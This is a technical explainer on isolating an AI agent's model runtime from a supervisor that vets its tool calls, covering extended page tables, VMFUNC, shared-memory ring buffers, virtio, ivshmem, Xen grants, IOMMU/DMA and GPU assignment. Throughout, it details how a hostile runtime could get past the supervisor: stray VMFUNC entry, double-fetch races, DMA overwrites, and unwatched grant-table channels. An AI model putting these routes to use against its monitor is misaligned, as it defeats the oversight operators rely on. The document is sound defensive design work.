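Five-level tables are for computers that need more than 48 bits of address. The March 2023 edition of Intel's manual lists four as the only valid EPT depth, but Intel also has a separate white paper on five-level paging and five-level EPT. Kuznetsov (2022) notes in *vmxcap*, a change to a tool that reports a processor's virtualization features, that Ice Lake server processors already have five-level EPT. Hypervisors don't have to use it. Zhang writes in *KVM*, a description of a change to that hypervisor, that KVM should keep four EPT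 levels for a guest whose physical addresses are shorter than 48 bits, even if the guest's own table has five levels. With five guest levels and four EPT levels, the formula gives 29.

Large pages reduce the number of memory reads because they end a walk early. A 2 MB page removes one level from its tree and a 1 GB page removes two. If the hypervisor uses 2 MB pages and the guest stays with 4 KB, the worst case falls from 24 reads to 19. It falls to 15 if both use 2 MB pages and to 8 if both use 1 GB pages.

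### What translation costs in practice

Most memory accesses need no walk because the processor caches the finished translation from guest-virtual page to host-physical page, with the permissions of both stages. While that entry remains cached, an access needs no more translation work than it would outside a virtual machine. The processor may also cache the upper parts of both trees, so a walk can often start near the bottom. *Phoenix* (2025), a paper on where to place page tables in machines with several processors, adds that the general data caches also help, since they can hold page-table entries.

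Early Intel processors with virtualization discarded their cached translations whenever they switched between guest and hypervisor. Later ones can label each translation with a number for the virtual processor it belongs to, so they can keep translations across switches. This matters for a runtime that causes many VM exits, for example by using virtual devices heavily.

The translation cache is small. *TierBPF* (2026), a paper on moving pages between fast and slow memory, estimates that it covers a few hundred kilobytes with 4 KB pages. A cache with 64 entries, for example, would cover 256 KB with 4 KB pages and 128 MB with 2 MB pages. *TierBPF* also estimates that a miss takes tens to hundreds of cycles and that translation can slow a program by up to 30%. These figures are for computers in general, not only virtual machines. In a virtual machine, a cached entry covers a full 2 MB only if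 both the guest and the hypervisor use large pages for that memory. Large pages can waste memory when a program uses only part of each one.

Programs slow down most when they access memory in random order and use much more of it than the cache covers. *Cichlid* (2019), a paper on managing physical memory in large machines, measured this with a benchmark that updates random places in a table. With large pages turned off, it compared ordinary Linux with Dune, a system that runs a process in guest mode with nested paging. The two were about equally fast with tables of 1 or 2 MB, but with larger tables, up to 128 MB, the benchmark took almost twice as long under Dune. The paper calls the benchmark a worst case.

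*Translation Pass-Through for Near-Native Paging Performance in VMs* (Bergman, Silberstein and colleagues, 2023) reports slowdowns of up to 2.4 times with nested paging and up to 1.4 times with shadow paging. Shadow paging can be faster because it needs only a single walk of up to four reads. It is slower when a guest often changes its page tables, because the hypervisor must handle the changes. A coding agent that starts many short-lived programs makes such changes constantly, so nested paging is probably the better choice for its guest.

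Bergman and colleagues also proposed a design that would avoid both overheads. In translation pass-through, the guest's page tables for selected programs contain host-physical addresses, so one walk is enough. The hypervisor keeps a separate record of which guest owns each physical page, and the processor checks it before allowing an access. An attacker in the guest kernel could write the supervisor's host-physical address into a page table, but the ownership check would block the access. Extended page tables and translation pass-through both protect the supervisor with a table that only the hypervisor can write.

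AMD's processors already have such an ownership table for confidential virtual machines, but it works only with nested paging and memory encryption, so Bergman and colleagues had to emulate the hardware they proposed. On PageRank, a program that ranks the nodes of a network, they estimated that pass-through would be twice as fast as nested paging and 1.2 times as fast as shadow paging. That estimate assumes the processor checks ownership while it walks the tables. When they modelled a simpler processor that does these two steps one after the other, a set of typical cloud programs ran 3% slower on average than without virtualization.

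These results probably overstate how much EPT would slow a model runtime that computes on the main processor. Such a runtime reads its weights mostly in long continuous stretches, so it needs a new translation about once per page rather than at every access. One pass through 16 GB of weights takes about 8,200 translations with 2 MB pages in both stages, and about 4.2 million with 4 KB pages. Neither *Cichlid* nor Bergman and colleagues measured a model runtime, but an operator who gives the runtime's guest large pages should see much less than a twofold slowdown.

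### Switching tables without a VM exit

A supervisor in its own virtual machine normally runs only when the hypervisor schedules it, unless it has a separate core. Intel's VMFUNC instruction allows a more direct switch. The hypervisor prepares a list of up to 512 EPT pointers for a virtual machine. Software inside the machine selects one by number, and the processor uses the new page tables from the next instruction on, without a VM exit. The guest can choose only from this list, and an out-of-range number or invalid pointer causes a VM exit.

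With VMFUNC, the runtime and the supervisor could share one virtual machine and still have different memory. The runtime's EPT would leave out the supervisor's private pages, and the supervisor's EPT would include them. To submit its request about accounts.pdf, the runtime would jump to a call gate, a small piece of code mapped in both EPTs. That code would execute VMFUNC and continue in the supervisor.

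Narayanan and Burtsev (2023) report in *The Opportunities and Limitations of Extended Page Table Switching for Fine-Grained Isolation* that the instruction takes 109 to 147 cycles, or at most 49 nanoseconds at 3 GHz. The call gate takes additional time to save and restore registers and set up a new stack. Memory protection keys, an Intel feature that divides the pages of a single page table into up to 16 groups, switch faster, in 20 to 26 cycles. But any program can execute the instruction that changes those keys, so a system that relies on the keys has to find and control every copy of that instruction in the runtime's code.

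Any program can also execute VMFUNC, and unlike a system call, it has no fixed entry point. The processor continues at the next address but now uses the other side's memory. If a hostile runtime could execute its own VMFUNC at an address of its choice, it might enter the supervisor's code partway through, skipping the check on the destination.

Narayanan and Burtsev give two ways to prevent this, and a design needs at least one of them. The first is to keep the two sides' virtual addresses from overlapping, except at the call gate. A VMFUNC anywhere else then leads to an unmapped address, and the processor raises a page fault. The second is to ensure that no executable bytes on either side can form a VMFUNC instruction. SkyBridge, a research system, does this by scanning and rewriting programs. Narayanan and Burtsev consider scanning exceptionally hard when programs load or generate code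 while running. Coding agents do that constantly, so their operators would have to rely on separate addresses.

VMFUNC leaves CR3 unchanged, so the guest-physical address in CR3 must also lead to a valid top page table under both EPTs. The simplest solution is for both sides to keep their top tables at the same guest-physical address. If that isn't possible, the two sides' guest-physical ranges must not overlap. The address of the caller's top table is then free on the other side, so the hypervisor can map the other side's top table there.

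Two further conditions apply when the isolated code runs at privilege level 0, as it did in Narayanan and Burtsev's work on isolating parts of the Linux kernel. They would also apply here if an attacker took control of the guest kernel under the runtime. First, the hypervisor must control access to sensitive hardware state, such as the control registers and the input and output ports. Second, the isolated code must not be able to write to its own page table, because it could then create overlapping addresses and defeat the protection against a stray VMFUNC.

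Narayanan and Burtsev meet the second condition by leaving the page table writable in EPT and making it read-only in the guest's own tables. The isolated code has to use virtual addresses, so its writes cause page faults, while the processor can still mark which entries it has used because its updates use guest-physical addresses. Making the page table read-only in EPT would also meet the condition, but it would be slow because each of the processor's updates would cause a VM exit.

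The supervisor's side of the call gate also can't trust the general-purpose registers it receives, including the stack pointer. It has to find its own stack from data that the runtime can't change. Interrupts need similar care, because one may arrive while the runtime's EPT is in use. A runtime with kernel privileges could set a false stack address beforehand, making the processor save its state over the kernel's memory. Narayanan and Burtsev prevent this by having the processor switch to a preset stack at every interrupt.

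They are unsure whether so many conditions are practical in a production system. Most cloud customers also already work inside a virtual machine and would need to run their own hypervisor inside it, which may be inefficient. The design still requires trust in the hypervisor, which writes every EPT on the list.

The time VMFUNC saves would hardly matter for a supervisor that checks tool calls. Even if an agent made a hundred requests a second, the supervisor would have 10 milliseconds for each, about 200,000 times as long as the switch takes. VMFUNC makes more sense for a monitor that must inspect the runtime many thousands of times a second. For tool calls, two separate virtual machines are safer, because the runtime then has no instruction that takes it into the supervisor's memory.

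## Passing data through memory that two virtual machines share

When the model runtime and the supervisor run in separate virtual machines, neither can access the other's memory, so the request about accounts.pdf needs a route between them. A virtual network would work, but each message would pass through networking code in both guests and in the hypervisor or its host. Shared memory needs much less code. The hypervisor sets up the region once, and the guests then exchange data with ordinary reads and writes that cause no VM exits.

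### One physical page in two guests

To share a page, the hypervisor puts its host-physical address in both guests' extended page tables. Each guest's entry has its own permission bits, so the two guests can have different rights to the same memory. Suppose the hypervisor sets aside 17 pages for requests and one page for replies:

| Buffer | Host-physical address | In the runtime's guest | In the supervisor's guest |
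|---|---|---|---|
| Requests (17 pages) | 0x2C0000000 | 0x280000000, read and write | 0x180000000, read only |
| Replies (1 page) | 0x2C0011000 | 0x280011000, read only | 0x180011000, read and write |

Each buffer carries data in one direction because only one guest can write to it. If an attacker takes over the runtime's guest kernel and marks the reply page as writable in the guest's own page table, a write to that page still causes an EPT violation. The hypervisor should also deny execute permission for the whole region, so that neither guest can run code the other has written there.

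The same byte has a different guest-physical address in each guest, so a pointer from one guest can't be used to find that byte in the other. Messages therefore use offsets from the start of the buffer, and the receiver has to check that each offset lies inside the buffer.

The runtime only needs to write to the request buffer, but it can also read it, because Intel processors don't allow write-only EPT entries. The hypervisor should fill the buffer's pages with zeros before mapping them, so that the runtime can't read their earlier contents. The runtime can then read only its own requests, as long as nothing else writes to the buffer.

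Arm's stage 2 does allow write-only mappings, because it has separate permission bits for reading and writing. QEMU, a program that emulates processors and devices, follows this rule in *target/arm*, a change to its code for Arm processors in which write permission depends on a single bit. If several runtimes shared one request buffer, write-only access would stop them from reading each other's requests but not from overwriting them, so a separate buffer for each runtime is safer on either kind of processor.

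### Ring buffers and virtio queues

If the request buffer held only one message, the runtime would have to wait for the supervisor to read it before writing the next. A ring buffer shortens the wait. It is an array of equal-sized slots that the sender fills in order, returning to the first slot after the last. The sender counts the messages it has written, and the receiver counts those it has taken. The difference is the number waiting. When that equals the number of slots, the ring is full and the sender has to pause.

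In the example, the request buffer has 16 slots of one page each, and the runtime keeps its count in the remaining page. The supervisor can't write there, so it publishes its own count in the reply page. If the counts have 16 bits, they return to 0 after 65,535, and the number of messages waiting is

(written − taken) mod 65,536.

For instance, if the runtime's count is 3 and the supervisor's is 65,534, five messages are waiting. The next message is in slot 14 (65,534 mod 16).

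The sender must write the message before raising the count. A processor may make writes visible to other cores in a different order, so the sender puts a memory barrier, an instruction that enforces the order, between the two steps. The barrier doesn't protect against a hostile runtime, which can raise the count without writing a message, so the supervisor's checks have to handle any bytes in the slot.

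Many virtual disks and network cards use rings that follow a standard called virtio. The standards body OASIS publishes it, and OASIS's *virtio v1.3* describes a queue between a driver, which runs in the guest, and a device, which is usually software outside the guest. (A draft of version 1.4 also exists, which Cullinane (2026), in *Invitation to comment on VIRTIO v1.4 CSD01*, opened for public review.)

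The queue consists of a descriptor table, an available ring and a used ring. Each 16-byte descriptor in the table holds a buffer's guest-physical address, length, flags and, if the message continues in another buffer, the number of the next descriptor. To send a message, the driver puts the number of its first descriptor in the available ring. When the device has finished with the message, it puts the same number in the used ring, along with the number of bytes it has written. With 256 entries, the descriptor table takes up 4,096 bytes, the available ring 518 and the used ring 2,054.

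In this layout, which OASIS calls a split virtqueue, only the driver writes the descriptor table and the available ring, and only the device writes the used ring. If the supervisor acted as the device, the hypervisor could enforce both rules with EPT. However, the standard only requires the used ring to start at a multiple of four bytes, so it can share a page with the available ring. The operator would have to put them in separate pages. A packed virtqueue, virtio's more compact layout, can't be divided like this because the driver and the device write to the same ring.

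A descriptor also contains a buffer address that the runtime chose. The supervisor should accept the descriptor only if the whole buffer lies inside the shared region. The OASIS standard forbids drivers to link descriptors into a loop, but a hostile runtime can do it anyway, and a supervisor that followed the loop would never finish. The supervisor should therefore stop once it has followed as many descriptors as the table has entries.

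### Who decides which memory the guests share

With QEMU, which often supplies the virtual devices for KVM, the operator decides whether two guests share memory. QEMU has a virtual device for this called ivshmem. According to QEMU's *Device Specification for Inter-VM shared memory device*, it appears to each guest as a PCI device, like a card plugged into the computer. The guest finds the device and maps its memory. On the host, this memory can be an ordinary shared-memory file. QEMU's *Inter-VM Shared Memory device* gives an example with a 1 MB file in /dev/shm, a directory that Linux processes use to share memory. Each virtual machine is a QEMU process on the host, and the two guests share memory because their QEMU processes do. The host can also read and write this memory.

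The plain form of ivshmem provides only memory. The doorbell form also lets guests interrupt each other, but it needs a helper program that gives each guest a number and connects it to the others. QEMU supplies an example of this program, marks it as unsuitable for production, and lists "The protocol is poorly designed" among the known bugs.

QEMU's specification describes a single region for all guests and doesn't divide it into parts with different access rights. In 2020 a Siemens engineer, Jan, in *[RFC] ivshmem v2*, proposed a version that does. It has one section that every guest can write, and an output section for each guest that only that guest can write and the others can read. Each section occupies whole pages, so the hypervisor can set its permissions separately. A read-only table lists every guest's state, and a guest's entry changes to zero when that guest resets or disconnects.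 The supervisor could detect from the table that the runtime's guest had restarted partway through a request.

Jan's hypervisor doesn't interpret the messages, which keeps its part of the code small. The proposal was a draft, though Jailhouse, a hypervisor that divides a machine into fixed parts, was already using the design. Every guest can read every output section, so two runtimes attached to one region could read each other's requests. An operator with several runtimes should therefore give each one a separate region to share with the supervisor.

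In Xen, the guests decide what to share, and *A Rough Introduction to Using Grant Tables* (Clark, 2005) explains how. The runtime's guest kernel writes an entry in its grant table, which it shares with Xen. The entry specifies a page, the virtual machine that may use it and whether that machine may write to it. The runtime's guest sends the entry's number to the supervisor's guest, which asks Xen to map the page. Xen checks the entry, maps the page and marks the entry as in use. When the supervisor has finished, its guest unmaps the page and the runtime's guest removes the entry.

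Xen's *Grant Table* describes the entry's number as a capability, a token that gives its holder a right. Neither guest needs special privileges or the page's real address. Grants make it easy to build two one-way buffers. The runtime's guest grants the supervisor read-only access to the request pages, and the supervisor's guest grants the runtime read-only access to the reply page.

Taking a page back is harder. Clark stresses that ending a grant prevents new mappings but doesn't revoke an existing one. If the supervisor reused the reply page for private data while the runtime's guest still had it mapped, the runtime could read that data, and a hostile guest might never unmap the page. According to FreeBSD's *grant table*, a copy of Xen's interface definitions, a guest must also check that the other side isn't using a page for writing before it changes a writable grant to read-only. The supervisor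 should therefore make its grants read-only from the start and share only pages it won't need for anything else.

Grant tables also let a captured guest kernel offer its pages to another virtual machine on the same computer. If that machine accepted, the two would have a channel that the supervisor doesn't watch. An operator who needs only one channel, between the runtime and the supervisor, is better off with a shared region that the hypervisor sets up before either guest starts and whose configuration neither guest can change.

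### Polling and interrupts

When the runtime raises its count, nothing alerts the supervisor. The supervisor can poll, reading the count repeatedly until it changes. Polling is fast and causes no VM exits, but it keeps a processor core busy even when no messages arrive.

The runtime can instead send an interrupt. With ivshmem, it does this by writing the supervisor's number to a doorbell register. The write normally causes a VM exit, and the hypervisor then delivers the interrupt to the supervisor's guest. Jan considered supporting hardware mailboxes that would carry the signal without a VM exit, but knew of no hardware that had them.

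Virtio can combine the two methods. While the receiver works through a batch of messages, it can tell the sender to stop sending notifications. If a message arrives after the receiver last checks the ring but before it turns notifications back on, the receiver could sleep while the message waits. To avoid this, OASIS recommends checking the ring once more after turning notifications back on.

A hostile runtime could waste the supervisor's time by ringing the doorbell constantly. OASIS requires both sides to cope with notifications that arrive without a message, but each one still interrupts the supervisor's work. The one-shot mode in Jan's draft is a better defence because it turns interrupts off after each delivery until the supervisor turns them on again. A runtime that never rings the doorbell only delays its own requests.

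Interrupts suit a supervisor that checks tool calls, because an agent may go many seconds without making one. Polling is better for a control system that has to respond within a few milliseconds.

### Sending accounts.pdf through two one-way buffers

The supervisor can't open accounts.pdf itself, because the file is in the runtime's guest. The runtime therefore has to pass the file's contents through the request buffer, along with its name and destination. If both sides have handled 40 messages so far, the exchange might go like this:

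1. The runtime writes its request into slot 8 (40 mod 16). The request gives an operation (send a file), a destination, a file name and a file size. The runtime then raises its count to 41.
2. The supervisor reads that count once and subtracts its own, which it keeps in private memory. One message is waiting. If the result were more than 16, the runtime would be faulty or hostile, and the supervisor would close the channel.
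3. The supervisor copies the whole slot, all 4,096 bytes, into private memory. It raises its count and publishes the new value in the reply page, so that the runtime can use the slot again.
4. The supervisor checks the copy. The operation must be one that it knows, each length must fit inside the message, the text must contain only permitted characters, and the file must not exceed the size limit. Only then does it look up the destination in the list of permitted addresses.
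5. The supervisor logs the request and decides. If it refuses, it writes a refusal in the reply page. If it agrees, it writes that the runtime may send the file.
6. The runtime sends the file in pieces through the same ring. A 300 KB file needs about 75 slots if each carries 4,000 bytes. The supervisor copies each piece and checks its length and position, and it stops if the total exceeds the size in the original request.
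7. When the file is complete, the supervisor opens the connection and sends its private copy to the destination in its private copy of the request. It then reports the result in the reply page.

The read-only mapping prevents the runtime from altering the replies. Even without it, the runtime couldn't get a connection by changing a refusal into a permission, because the supervisor would still not open the connection. The mapping matters more if other programs rely on the replies, or if the supervisor reads its own count back from the shared page instead of keeping it in private memory.

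The supervisor has read-only access to the request buffer as a precaution against its own mistakes. For example, a supervisor that holds real passwords can't accidentally write one into the buffer, where the runtime could read it.

### Why the supervisor copies before it checks

Suppose the supervisor saved time by checking the request directly in the shared slot. It would read the destination, find it on the list, and then read it again to open the connection. Between the two reads, the runtime, running on another core, could replace the destination with a server that isn't on the list, and the supervisor would connect to that server. Programmers call this mistake a double fetch, because the program reads the same data twice and assumes that it hasn't changed.

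The length fields can also cause a buffer overflow if the supervisor reads a length in shared memory once to check it and again to decide how many bytes to copy. The runtime can raise the length between the two reads. The supervisor then copies more than its private buffer can hold and overwrites the memory after it, which might contain the list of permitted addresses. Copying a fixed number of bytes avoids this, because no field in the message affects the size of the copy.

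EPT doesn't prevent either attack because it checks each access separately, and every access here is allowed. The runtime may write to the request buffer, and the supervisor may read it. No permission bit specifies that a value must stay the same between reads. Making the buffer read-only for the supervisor doesn't help, because the runtime can still write to it.

The runtime can also change the slot while the supervisor is copying it, which leaves the supervisor with a mixture of old and new bytes. This is harmless because the runtime could have sent the same bytes deliberately, and they no longer change once copied. The supervisor either rejects them or acts on exactly the bytes it checked.

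Copying the value in the program's source code may not be enough to prevent a second read. The compiler may produce code that reads the shared memory again because this is more efficient than keeping the copied value. Programmers have to mark such reads so that the compiler cannot repeat them.

Virtio lets a driver read several fields consistently, but only if the device follows the protocol. OASIS warns that a driver can't read a device's settings in one indivisible step if they take up several fields or more than 32 bits. The device therefore keeps a generation count, which it changes whenever its settings might have changed. The driver reads the count, then the settings, then the count again, and starts over if the two counts differ. A hostile device could defeat this check by changing the settings without changing the count.

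The hypervisor could make checking in place safe by temporarily removing the runtime's write permission. It would have to change the runtime's EPT entries, clear the cached translations on every core that the runtime uses, wait for the check, and then undo the change. For a 4 KB message, this would almost certainly take longer than copying. If memory can be copied at 10 GB a second, copying the message takes about 0.4 microseconds and copying all of accounts.pdf takes about 30. Removing write permission makes sense only when the supervisor has to inspect much more data, such as many gigabytes.

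### How this differs from shared memory between processes

Two processes can also share physical pages and hold different rights to them, and a supervisor in either design has to distrust what it reads. The designs differ in several other ways:

| | Two processes | Two virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| What writes the permissions | The shared kernel | The hypervisor |
| Whether the sender can also read its buffer | Yes, on x86-64 | Yes with EPT; on Arm the hypervisor can forbid it |
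| How a reader could gain write access | By asking the kernel for a new mapping, if it holds a writable descriptor | Only if the hypervisor or, in Xen, the guest that owns the page allows it |
| Whether the sender can permanently freeze a message | Yes, by sealing the memory file | No |
| Whether the sender can shrink the memory during a read | Yes, unless a seal forbids it | No |
| How one side alerts the other | Through the kernel, or the receiver polls | Through the hypervisor, or the receiver polls |
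| What a captured kernel under the runtime can change | Both programs' memory | The runtime's guest and the buffers that the runtime may write |

Freezing a message is easier between processes, because the supervisor can check a sealed memory file without copying it. Ivshmem, virtio queues and grant tables have no equivalent of sealing, so a supervisor in its own virtual machine has to copy the message. Copying accounts.pdf takes only 30 microseconds.

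However, seals fail if an attacker takes over the shared kernel. With two virtual machines, an attacker who takes over the runtime's kernel controls only what the runtime writes, which the supervisor already treats as hostile.

With QEMU and KVM, the host's security matters to both designs. An attacker who takes over a QEMU process gains that process's access to the host's files, so the operator should make sure that only the two QEMU processes can open the file behind the shared region. The host's kernel can still read the file, and hiding the channel from the host requires a confidential virtual machine.

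### A neural network and a safety monitor under CLARE

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes two working systems that Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built with this structure. Each runs a neural network in one virtual machine and a safety monitor in another, under a Type-1 hypervisor called CLARE. Some of the researchers work for Accelerat, which makes CLARE.

The network runs under Linux in an untrusted domain called the rich domain. The safe domain contains the monitor and a simpler backup controller, and it alone controls the motors. Normally the safe domain carries out the network's commands. When the monitor detects danger, it switches to the backup controller, and it switches back once the danger has passed. Engineers call this arrangement a Simplex architecture. The monitor acts as a supervisor, but it checks movements instead of tool calls.

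In the first system, the network balances a pole that swings freely at the end of a rotating arm. The safe domain runs a small real-time operating system on one processor core, and the rich domain runs Linux and the network on the other three. Every 4 milliseconds, the safe domain measures the angles of the arm and the pole, sends them to the rich domain and reads the command that comes back. The channel holds only the latest value in each direction. This suits a pendulum, for which old measurements are useless, but a supervisor of tool calls needs a ring buffer so that it doesn't lose requests.

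The monitor bases its decision on the pole's actual state, regardless of how the network chose its command. It combines the two angles and their speeds into a vector x and computes an instability index, xᵀPx, where P is a fixed matrix. States with an index below 1 lie inside an ellipsoid, and the researchers estimate that the backup controller can recover from any of them. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the backup controller, and it lets the network resume only when the index has fallen below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching between controllers.

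This is not quite a guarantee, because a single bad command could carry the pole from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state before the next check. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict each command's effect before allowing it. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because time was short and their ellipsoid was conservative, and they report that the problem never occurred in their experiments.

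In each of 10,000 timed cycles, the safe domain sent the state, the network computed and the command returned. This full exchange took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds. The period is 4,000 microseconds, so the slowest exchange finished with 24 microseconds to spare. The safe domain took at most 3.7 microseconds to write the state and 3.2 to read the command, so most of the delay arose on the Linux side, which includes the network's computation. The monitor also checks that fresh commands are arriving, so the backup controller can take over if Linux is late.

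The second system is a four-wheeled rover that drives along a corridor. CLARE gives it two shared buffers, one for each direction of data flow. The safe domain can only write to the first buffer and the rich domain can only read it. These permissions are reversed for the second. The rover has an Arm processor, where stage 2 can enforce write-only access. On an Intel machine, each sender could also read the buffer it writes to.

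Nesti and colleagues sent a 64-byte message from the safe domain to the rich domain and back 10,000 times. More than 99% of the round trips took 10 microseconds or less, which is a ten-thousandth of the rover's 100-millisecond control cycle. The channel would also add very little delay for a supervisor of tool calls, even if larger messages took many times as long.

The rover's safe domain uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to walls and obstacles. It passes three distances to the network, which returns a speed and a turning rate. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor limits the speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and finally stops the rover until a person approves a restart. In one test, the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.

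A simulated attack through the rich domain's internet connection doubled the network's output, which raised the rover's top speed from 1 to 2 metres a second. The rover swerved more and came closer to the walls, and the monitor reduced its speed several times, mostly in the bends. The rover reached the end of the course without a collision or a safety stop.

This test shows that the monitor can contain bad commands, but it provides little evidence about the memory boundary. The researchers built the speed multiplier into the rich domain themselves and concede that using it may not count as a proper cyber-attack. Their simulated attacker didn't take over the Linux kernel, send malformed messages, change data during a check or attack CLARE. The rover's safe domain also runs Linux and a large robotics framework, so its trusted computing base is much bigger than the pendulum's.

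A speed is much easier to check than a tool call. The monitor can cap any speed the network sends and use its own laser scanner to judge the danger. A supervisor that receives accounts.pdf has no similar instrument for determining whether the firm wants the file to leave.

The networks were also far smaller than a language model, which has billions of parameters. The pendulum's network has 769 and the rover's about 10,700. Both ran on ordinary processor cores, which checked their memory accesses against the stage 2 page tables. A large model would normally run on a graphics processor, which reads and writes memory without going through those tables.

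## Devices and GPUs reach memory by another path

Extended page tables limit what a guest's instructions can read and write, but devices also read and write memory. When a network card sends accounts.pdf, its driver puts the file's address and length in a queue, and the card fetches the bytes from memory by itself. This is called direct memory access (DMA), and it saves the processor from copying every byte. A graphics processor (GPU) uses DMA to fetch commands and load a model's weights.

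A DMA request doesn't use CR3 or the EPT pointer, so neither set of page tables applies to it. Suppose an attacker has taken over the runtime's guest kernel, and the guest controls a GPU directly. EPT still stops the processor from writing to the supervisor's list of permitted addresses at 0x31F402000, but the attacker can program the GPU to copy data there. If nothing else checks the request, the GPU overwrites the list without causing a page fault or an EPT violation.

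This problem arises when the hypervisor assigns a real device to a guest. It doesn't arise with emulated devices, because the guest communicates only with software in the hypervisor or host, and that software directs the real device. Intel suggests that assigning a device may give the best performance for guests that use devices heavily, but warns that it needs extra hardware, the IOMMU, to keep the device within the guest's memory.

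### How the IOMMU translates a request

The IOMMU sits between the devices and memory. Suppose the runtime's GPU is device 0, function 0, on bus 59, and it writes to address 0x1A2B3E48. In the basic mode that Intel describes, the translation goes like this:

1. The request arrives with a 16-bit source identifier. Eight bits give the bus, five the device and three the function.
2. The IOMMU reads entry 59 of the root table, which has one entry for each of 256 possible buses. The entry points to the context table for bus 59.
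3. The device and function numbers select entry 0 of that context table. This entry assigns the GPU to a domain, such as a virtual machine, and points to the domain's page tables.
4. The IOMMU walks these tables much as the processor walks EPT, and the last entry holds the page address 0x25D7C9000.
5. If the entries permit writing, the IOMMU adds the offset E48 and sends the write to 0x25D7C9E48. If an entry is missing or forbids writing, it blocks the request and can report a fault.

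The hypervisor has given the GPU and the guest the same mapping, so the guest's processor reaches the same byte through EPT. The attacker's write to 0x31F402000 now fails in the IOMMU for the same reason it fails in EPT.

With EPT, the hypervisor can wait until memory is first used to fill in the tables. It can't do this with the tables for most devices, because most devices can't repeat a failed DMA request. It normally has to keep all of the guest's memory in place for as long as the device is assigned. An 8 GB guest with its own GPU therefore takes up 8 GB even if its programs use only 3 GB.

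### What the hypervisor has to configure

The hypervisor must put every device in a domain, because a single device with overly broad memory access is enough to break the isolation if the runtime can direct it. Even unused devices need a domain, though it can be one with no memory. Large servers have many devices. *Making the NOVA Microhypervisor fit for thousands of Devices and Interrupts* (Steinberg, 2026) lists a machine with 451 devices and ten IOMMUs.

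The device's permissions also have to match the guest's. In the shared-memory channel, the runtime may read the reply page but not write to it. If the IOMMU let the runtime's GPU write to that page, the runtime could use the GPU to change the replies despite the read-only EPT entry. The simplest solution is to leave the whole channel out of the GPU's IOMMU tables.

When the hypervisor takes a page away from a guest, it must clear the IOMMU's cached translations as well as the processor's. Some devices keep their own translation cache and send requests with addresses they have already translated. A hostile device could put any address in such a request. In August 2024 Intel added to its specification an optional table that the IOMMU can use to check the access rights of these requests. On computers that don't support this table, the operator should turn off translation caching in any device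 that the runtime directs.

On Intel computers, a device sends an interrupt by writing to a reserved range of addresses, and the write determines which processor receives the interrupt and what kind it is. Any device that can perform DMA can therefore forge interrupts. To restrict them, the hypervisor needs a separate interrupt-remapping table, which controls which interrupts each device can send and where they go.

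A device could also alter the IOMMU's tables at start-up, while the hypervisor is still writing them. Newer Intel hardware has a mode that blocks all DMA until the tables are ready.

Even with correct tables, the IOMMU can check only the requests that reach it. The Linux kernel document *VFIO*, which covers the framework for assigning devices, explains that two functions of one card may exchange data inside the card, and that some bridges pass data between devices without involving the IOMMU. Other bridges hide which device sent a request. Linux puts devices that it can't isolate from one another into a group and allows each group only one owner. If the GPU and the network card are in the same group, the operator can't safely give one to the runtime and the other to the supervisor. Moving one to a different slot sometimes solves this.

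Linux can also give a program direct access to a device without an IOMMU, through a setting with "unsafe" in its name. A runtime with this access could use the device to overwrite the supervisor's memory, regardless of what the page tables contain. The hypervisor writes the IOMMU's tables, so they don't protect against an attacker who controls the host. Confidential virtual machines therefore need a protected form of device assignment.

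### DMA isolation in NOVA

NOVA is an open-source hypervisor designed to have a small trusted computing base. BlueRock announced a release in June 2026 that added DMA isolation on AMD processors. According to BlueRock, this isolation is on by default, controls access separately for each device and each page of memory, and aborts forbidden requests. NOVA can optionally record the resulting faults. An operator should turn recording on for the runtime's devices, because these faults are as useful to a supervisor as unexplained EPT violations.

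BlueRock's chief executive, Harold Byun, says in Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* that drivers make up a large part of every operating system and are usually its lowest-quality code. He says that without an IOMMU, a compromised driver can use DMA to read or change any memory. BlueRock's announcement gives no performance measurements, so it doesn't show how much the checks slow a GPU or network card. Help Net Security notes that the project is still experimental.

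In NOVA, a program must hold a capability for a device to connect it to a region of memory. Steinberg writes that each device's entry in Arm's IOMMU is 512 bits long and NOVA can't write it in one indivisible step. NOVA therefore marks the entry as valid only after filling in the rest, so that the IOMMU never uses a half-written one.

### Three ways to give the runtime a GPU

A model runtime in a virtual machine can have direct access to a whole GPU, to part of one, or to none. If it has none, another program submits its work to the GPU. The table compares these three arrangements with one in which two processes share a GPU driver.

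| Arrangement | Who runs the GPU driver | What the supervisor can see | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU | The runtime's guest | Requests sent through the channel, but not the GPU's work | Nobody else can use the idle capacity |
| Partition or virtual function | The runtime's guest, sometimes with a manager on the hypervisor's side | The same, plus any usage data that the manager reports | Fixed shares, possible licence fees and more trusted code |
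| Mediated interface | A separate guest or a host program | Every job the runtime submits, if the mediator reports them | Some delay, and a mediator that must handle hostile input |
| Two processes, one driver | The shared kernel | What the kernel and driver report | A driver flaw can expose the supervisor |

The hypervisor can assign a whole GPU to the runtime's guest, and the IOMMU then confines the GPU to that guest's memory. Red Hat's *Designing multitenant GPU infrastructure isolation across virtualization and Kubernetes platforms* describes this as exclusive ownership, which the hypervisor enforces through VFIO. The GPU driver is large, but it runs in the guest's kernel, which is already outside the supervisor's trusted computing base. A flaw in the driver gives an attacker nothing beyond that guest and its GPU.

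The supervisor can't observe what the GPU computes, though it can still check tool calls. To stop the runtime, the hypervisor may have to reset the GPU as well as pause the guest's virtual processors, because the GPU may continue with work it has already received.

The main drawback is unused capacity. In *Breaking the Tradeoff*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues cite a production cluster at Alibaba where the GPUs' computing units were less than 25% busy most of the time and nearly half of the GPU memory was stranded. A supervisor that uses its own model to judge requests would need a second GPU.

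Some GPUs can be divided in hardware. NVIDIA (2025) describes Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which splits a card into as many as seven instances, each with its own processors, cache, memory controllers and paths to memory. A 40 GB A100 has eight memory slices and seven processor slices, so seven equal instances get 5 GB each and leave 5 GB unused. Two 20 GB instances can have three processor slices each, which leaves one processor slice idle.

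A device can also appear as several virtual functions, each with its own source identifier. The IOMMU can then use different page tables for each function, and the hypervisor can assign the functions to different guests.

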